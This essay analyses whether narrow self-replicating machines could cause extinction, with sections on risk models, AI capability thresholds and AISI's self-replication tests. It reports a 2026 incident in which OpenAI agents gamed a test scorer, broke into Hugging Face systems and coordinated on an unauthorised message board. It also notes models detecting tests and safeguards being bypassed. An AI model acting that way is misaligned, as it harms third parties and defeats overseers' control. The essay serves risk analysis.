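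A rigid replicator needs none of these safeguards. It checks each paperclip with a gauge, and nothing it learns can change the gauge. In this respect, a narrow system might stay truer to its goal than a far more intelligent one. But the replicator couldn't repair the faulty clock. A general engineer could find the fault, correct it in the next generation, and invent better protection against copying errors if the original scheme proved too weak.

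Sending repairs from home would help only the nearest colonies, because most would eventually be out of contact. Barlow also warns that allowing updates would make his probes more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses. A replicator that accepts no messages is safe from forged orders to stop, but it can't receive corrections.

The designers could reduce the problem by waiting. If they spent a million years running tests on nearby stars, they would lose very little territory and would probably find the faulty clock and many other mistakes, but they would not learn how a probe behaves after three billion years in flight.

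So rigidity protects the goal but makes the system less likely to survive its own mistakes. A rigid converter that fails will more often stop, leaving part of the accessible universe untouched, than turn to some other goal. A converter that learns has a better chance of finishing, but by then it may be making something other than what it set out to make. Designers could try to combine a fixed goal with a repair system that can learn. But, like the engineering AI that had to fix its own factories on Mercury, a converter that could repair any fault would no longer be narrow in competence.

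## What does the answer change in the analysis of AI risk?

A converter could kill everyone on Earth and still fail to convert the accessible universe, for example by breaking down halfway across the galaxy. Many of the reasons to doubt that a narrow system could complete the conversion are therefore not reasons to think people would be safe from it. Risk analysis depends much more on how a disaster could begin and whether anyone could stop it in time.

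### Technology, release and failure to stop it

A self-replicating machine can harm us only if the technology to build it exists (*T*), someone or something releases it (*R*), and nobody stops it (*N*). The probability of disaster is

P(*T*) × P(*R* | *T*) × P(*N* | *T*, *R*)

where the vertical bar means "given". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a forum post about such calculations, calls a model of this kind conjunctive, because every condition has to hold. The disaster can't be more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the likeliest of them. Release by itself is disjunctive, since a specialised system, a general AI or a group of people could each do it.

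If only a superintelligence could invent the machine, P(*T*) would be zero until a superintelligence existed. Without that requirement, the danger could start earlier, but only if the technology could also arrive earlier. As an example with invented figures, suppose that people could build a dangerous replicator 20 years before anyone builds general AI, that the chance of a release is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that people fail to stop half of the releases. Those 20 years would add about one percentage point to the total risk. If people need general AI to design the replicator, there is no such period, and narrow systems add no risk. Any analysis of general AI should already include the risk that it designs a replicator or harms us in some other way.

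Karnofsky's huge population of human-level AIs would also make the danger arrive sooner, but those AIs are general, so they don't make narrow systems any more dangerous.

General AI looks likely to come before a machine that can build all its own parts from rock, because nobody seems close to such a machine and current AI systems already do advanced work in many fields. A narrow mechanical replicator may therefore be a danger separate from general AI only briefly, or never. Biological replicators such as viruses, however, already exist, and people can alter them without general AI. A virus can be dangerous even though it can't make paperclips.

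Accepting that a narrow system could be dangerous may raise P(*T*), but its narrowness lowers P(*N* | *T*, *R*). People have a better chance of stopping a replicator that can't learn, as they stopped smallpox.

### Extinction needs only the earliest steps

Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, but people need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and tolerable temperatures. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) therefore argues that most possible states of the Earth would kill us, and that an AI system that transformed the planet unstoppably would probably do so too, unless people had worked hard to make it safe. The paper calls this the human fragility argument and compares the transformed Earth to an arbitrary planet, which we would expect to be uninhabitable. The comparison is slightly unfair because someone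 would have designed the system, but a designer who cared only about paperclips would have no reason to preserve the oxygen people need.

By a rough calculation, self-copying machines could cause human extinction while they still weighed less than a ten-billionth as much as the Earth. Ellery's full-grown factory module weighs 20 tonnes and uses two megawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Three billion such modules running on nuclear power at the Earth's surface would warm the planet by roughly 10 °C. Two more doublings would bring the warming to about 40 °C, if the climate responded in proportion, and would leave hardly anywhere to live or grow food. Starting from a single module, this would take about 34 doublings.

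The machines might not need to be on Earth to endanger it. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines mine Mercury for material and surround the sun with solar collectors in about three decades. The Earth would freeze unless someone arranged for sunlight to reach it.

None of this requires interstellar travel, mining the sun or a way to turn hydrogen into steel. The system also doesn't have to stay on course for long. It needs only 34 doublings, and Kowald's inaccurate probes last for 45 generations. At one doubling every six months, that takes 17 years, so a clock that failed after 292 years would fail too late to stop it. The remaining difficulty is human opposition, which would be strongest at this stage.

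Universe-scale conversion therefore mainly changes how much is at stake. Human extinction alone would prevent whatever our descendants would have done with other galaxies. Conversion would also take those galaxies from any other species that might have used them, including one that evolved on Earth after us. If the product were dolorium, matter arranged to suffer, the result could be far worse than an empty universe. These possibilities matter a great deal to people who care about the distant future, but acting on them would mostly mean preventing the same first steps.

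### Danger defined by effects and abilities

Critch and Krueger deliberately start from "prepotent" AI rather than superintelligence. They call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed to. Changing the kind of transformation doesn't count as stopping it. A "system" can be any collection of automated decision-making units, so a factory network can qualify as well as a single mind.

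The definition concerns effects, and a system can come to meet it after people have deployed it. Suppose that people can destroy at most *D* replicators a day, and that the replicators double every *t* days. The population shrinks only while it is smaller than

*D* × *t* / ln 2

Replicators can become unstoppable without any individual machine becoming more intelligent. Once their population passes a certain limit, they multiply faster than people can destroy them, unless people find a faster way to do so. If people can destroy 100 factories a day and the factories double every six months, the limit is about 26,000 factories, which a single factory would reach in a little over seven years. If people can destroy 100,000 microscopic machines a day and the machines double daily, the limit is about 144,000, which a single machine would reach in 17 days.

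Critch and Krueger list three abilities that might make a system prepotent: doing independent research better than the world's top scientists and engineers combined, manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources, and replicating quickly. Fast replication requires the least intelligence. A virus can destroy a much larger organism without being more intelligent in any ordinary sense, because it only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system, which Critch and Krueger call "a domain-specific problem".

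This is the paper's strongest support for Pearce, but it shows only that such a thing is possible in principle. Unlike a body, humanity can develop a vaccine or close an airport, so a narrow replicator would have to grow faster than people could learn to fight it.

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala describes the usual argument for AI risk, which is that an AGI could become superintelligent and that superintelligence would let it take over the world. He points out that superintelligence matters here only because it is assumed to include whatever skills a takeover requires, so a "dumb" AGI with just those skills would be equally worrying. He calls these skills crucial capabilities and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

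How much skill an AI needs to become a major threat depends on the society around it. An AI that can design pathogens is more dangerous in a world with poor defences against disease, so it could become a major threat without any change to its software if those defences weakened. Sotala adds that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear arsenal.

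He also considers harm short of a takeover. An AI has what he calls a major strategic advantage if it could cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. If several AIs have goals that conflict with ours, each might act early, even with a poor chance of success, because waiting would give a rival time to act first. A failed attempt could still kill millions of people and weaken the institutions that would have to deal with the next attempt.

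Sotala's "dumb" AI is still an AGI, so his main example doesn't show that narrow competence is enough. In the chapter's abstract, Sotala claims more broadly that crucial capabilities could appear anywhere between near-term "narrow AI" and superintelligence. This is easier to believe about a catastrophe than about a takeover. A program that is good only at designing pathogens could help someone kill millions of people, but it couldn't take control of the world.

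### Would narrow AI be safer?

Many people would draw the opposite lesson and try to keep AI narrow. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the economist Wim Naudé argues that narrow AI "minimizes AI existential risk", though he accepts that other safety problems remain.

Naudé's argument relies on the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, you can list the possible outcomes in advance and give each a probability. In a large world, you can't anticipate some outcomes. Naudé says that AI systems built to maximise expected utility are very clever but work only in small worlds, such as a search engine's. One study he describes shows how badly learning can transfer. Simulated agents that learned how much to save when they were poor saved the wrong amounts when they were rich.

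Naudé has good reason to be reassured about a chess engine, which cannot plan around an owner who wants to switch it off. But his conclusion also depends on his view that the AI of 2022 was narrow and nowhere near AGI. That description no longer fits the leading models, which write software, look for security flaws and advise on biology.

The more basic problem is that a system with a small world can have large effects, as a virus does. A replicator might have complete instructions for refining nickel that list every outcome of the process but leave out the town next to the refinery. Naudé's account of decision theory allows for this. He notes that the standard rule counts only outcomes that matter to the agent choosing. He adds that one could subtract the harm to everyone else, but calls doing so "a formidable problem".

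Making an AI system narrow lowers the risk if the system would have to outwit us to cause harm, but lowers it much less if the system would only have to replicate. A narrow design may even be dangerous because it leaves out the information the system would need to recognize when to stop.

### Where developers draw the line

AI companies now set many of their safety thresholds by ability, roughly as Sotala's argument recommends. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced the first model it had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Anthropic (2026) reported separate judgements about weapons and AI research in a summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5.

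| Model | Ability | What reaching the threshold involves | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or planning and carrying out new attacks from a general goal | Reached |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helping someone with basic technical training to make one | Treated as reached |
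| Claude Opus 5.5 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Standing in for scarce human expertise | Not reached |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | AI research | Replacing the company's research staff, or greatly speeding up progress | Not reached |

None of these thresholds requires superintelligence, and a model can reach one without reaching the others. OpenAI also applies its safeguards to both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model.

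But the companies are measuring specific abilities in general systems. Opus 5.5 is one model with a score in each field, and the reasons it fell short on novel weapons were fairly general. According to Anthropic, it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise missed. It scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a replacement for its researchers would reach 85%.

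These are a developer's judgements about its own product, although Anthropic says that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reached consistent findings about AI research. The judgements suggest that inventing something new takes more than deep knowledge of one field. The same is probably true of inventing a replicator.

No threshold in the table mentions self-copying machinery. The nearest is Anthropic's higher threshold for autonomy, which covers AI that could do the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress might be dangerous. An AI that could design a replicator would probably reach that threshold, but a simple replicator designed by people would not, because it couldn't do research.

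### Tests of self-replication

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models could copy themselves, though only as software. To design its benchmark, RepliBench, AISI worked backwards from this outcome and identified four abilities it would require: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping the copy running. It divided these into 20 evaluations containing 86 tasks. In one, a model has to pass the identity checks that banks and other financial companies use.

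AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government published in December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running.

AISI says the models would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without being noticed. For example, if a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would have about a 13% chance of completing all four, even if no one tried to stop it. The tasks are also simpler than the real actions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.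 The figures are more than a year old, and later models may well do better.

A model with a perfect score on software replication tests would still be far from a self-replicating probe. A probe has to make its own computers, whereas a copied model runs on computers that people built and supply with electricity. People could therefore stop every copy by shutting down enough machines, though the shutdown would do them great harm. Software replication still matters to the risk because it would make a general AI harder to stop while it worked on other things. The test results are very weak evidence about whether a system that could only copy itself would be dangerous, since the models that do well on these tests can do much else.

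### A confined aim with broad abilities

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. In METR's reconstruction, as reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents were trying to understand how the program that scored the test worked. Greenblatt says that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

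The agents had a very narrow aim, since nothing outside the test affected their score, but their abilities were broad. They wrote software, divided up work and got into a stranger's network, none of which a chess engine could do to improve its position. The system was therefore narrow only in the sense of having a single goal. The incident shows that a generally capable system can do harm in pursuit of a small goal, but it does not support the idea that narrow competence is enough.

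The incident counts somewhat against Müller and Cannon, who saw no reason why a system that can look beyond its original task wouldn't also question its goal. These agents looked well beyond the task and apparently kept to the goal. One incident can't settle this, because the agents were far from superintelligent and their motives are hard to reconstruct. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined had been spoofed.

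OpenAI later built tests based on the attack, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard problem. OpenAI says that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without the usual safeguards. Astra, which is better at hacking, never tried it. If that result holds outside the tests, training can make a release less likely even as the dangerous ability grows. But these are OpenAI's own tests, and AISI notes that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

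### What to watch for

If conversion required superintelligence, people could watch one overall measure of AI ability and worry when it got high enough. If a narrow system is enough, they have to watch particular abilities and the defences against them, since a threat can also grow when defences weaken.

For physical replicators, the most informative signs would come from engineering. One is the share of its own parts that a machine can make. Going from 99% to 100% would matter more than going from 50% to 90%, because the machine would no longer need parts from anyone else. Other signs are how fast it doubles, whether it can make its own chips, and whether it can repair faults its designers hadn't foreseen. A replicator that grew quickly but needed people for every repair would be much easier to stop.

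Tests also have to cover groups of AI systems. Critch and Krueger expect the creators of any powerful AI system to copy and sell it, and competitors to reproduce what it can do. The Hugging Face attack suggests that a company that tests one model alone may learn little about what a thousand copies can do together.

A narrow system might give more warning than a general one. If it couldn't represent people watching it, it wouldn't hide what it was doing, though people could still miss machines too small to see. A general system might conceal its plans, so minor incidents are especially valuable as warnings. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. A warning is useful only if someone finds its cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent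 root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside researchers should establish whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave and whether the planned remedy would work, though it accepts that a full investigation could take months.

### Limits on generality

Limiting the general capabilities of AI systems would be an effective precaution if the danger comes from systems that invent the machinery and defeat the opposition themselves. It would also deprive people of the most capable help in designing a replicator. But it wouldn't stop people who already had a design, and it wouldn't make the replicator harmless, since the replicator may have almost no intelligence to limit.

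A general system is also hard to make narrow after training. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and offers Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved users, but it says they are the same model with different safeguards, so anyone who gets past the safeguards has the whole model. AISI has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has tested, using methods that work on many kinds of harmful request. For one recent model this took an expert more than seven hours, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. That is progress, but people can cheaply remove trained refusals from models whose weights are public. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might work better, and AISI mentions early evidence that this can prevent a harmful ability while preserving useful ones.

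Commercial pressure works against any rule that limits AI systems to narrow tasks. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand over tasks to narrow systems, and repeated upgrades make some of those systems general. Nobody decides to build a general AI, and by the time people notice, too much depends on it. Sotala also lists reasons why people might deliberately give an AI more freedom, such as competition, ideology, crime, desperation or confidence that it is safe, and a rule against generality would have to withstand all of them.

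Restricting the replicator is a separate decision from restricting the AI that designs it. Barlow and Ellery would both limit a probe's intelligence for safety. That makes sense while people can still reach the probe, because it couldn't outwit them. But once the probe has left the solar system, limiting its intelligence also removes the last thing that might detect mistaken instructions.

### Overseeing machines that copy themselves

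The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to intervene, we had better be "quite sure" that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Critch and Krueger, who quote him, say that people need to be able to understand a system, instruct it and regain control when instructions fail. For a replicator, most of this has to happen before release. Inspectors could learn about every copy by examining one design. But an off switch built into the first machine won't stop later copies that have lost it or are too far away to receive the signal.

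A replicator would be safest if it couldn't make all of its own parts. If a factory made 99% of its mass but depended on chips from a supplier on Earth, people could end its growth by stopping the deliveries. This would work even if the factory stopped following its instructions, and a copying error is very unlikely to enable it to make chips, so it is stronger protection than Barlow's limit on the number of generations. The drawback is that the factory's owner could save money by making the last 1% on site. Regulators could treat that final step as the dangerous one and require permission for it, however unintelligent the machine was.

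They would also have to decide who is responsible for the copies. Critch and Krueger ask, without settling the question, whether system A has brought about a disaster if it builds system B and B causes the disaster. The same question arises each time a replicator copies itself. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising what their companies do in space, so a government would at least be answerable for a company's mine on Mercury.

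Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as evidence that people can cooperate to control a technology. Governments signed it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. That was quick for a treaty, but in the same period a factory that doubled every six months would become about 270 million factories.
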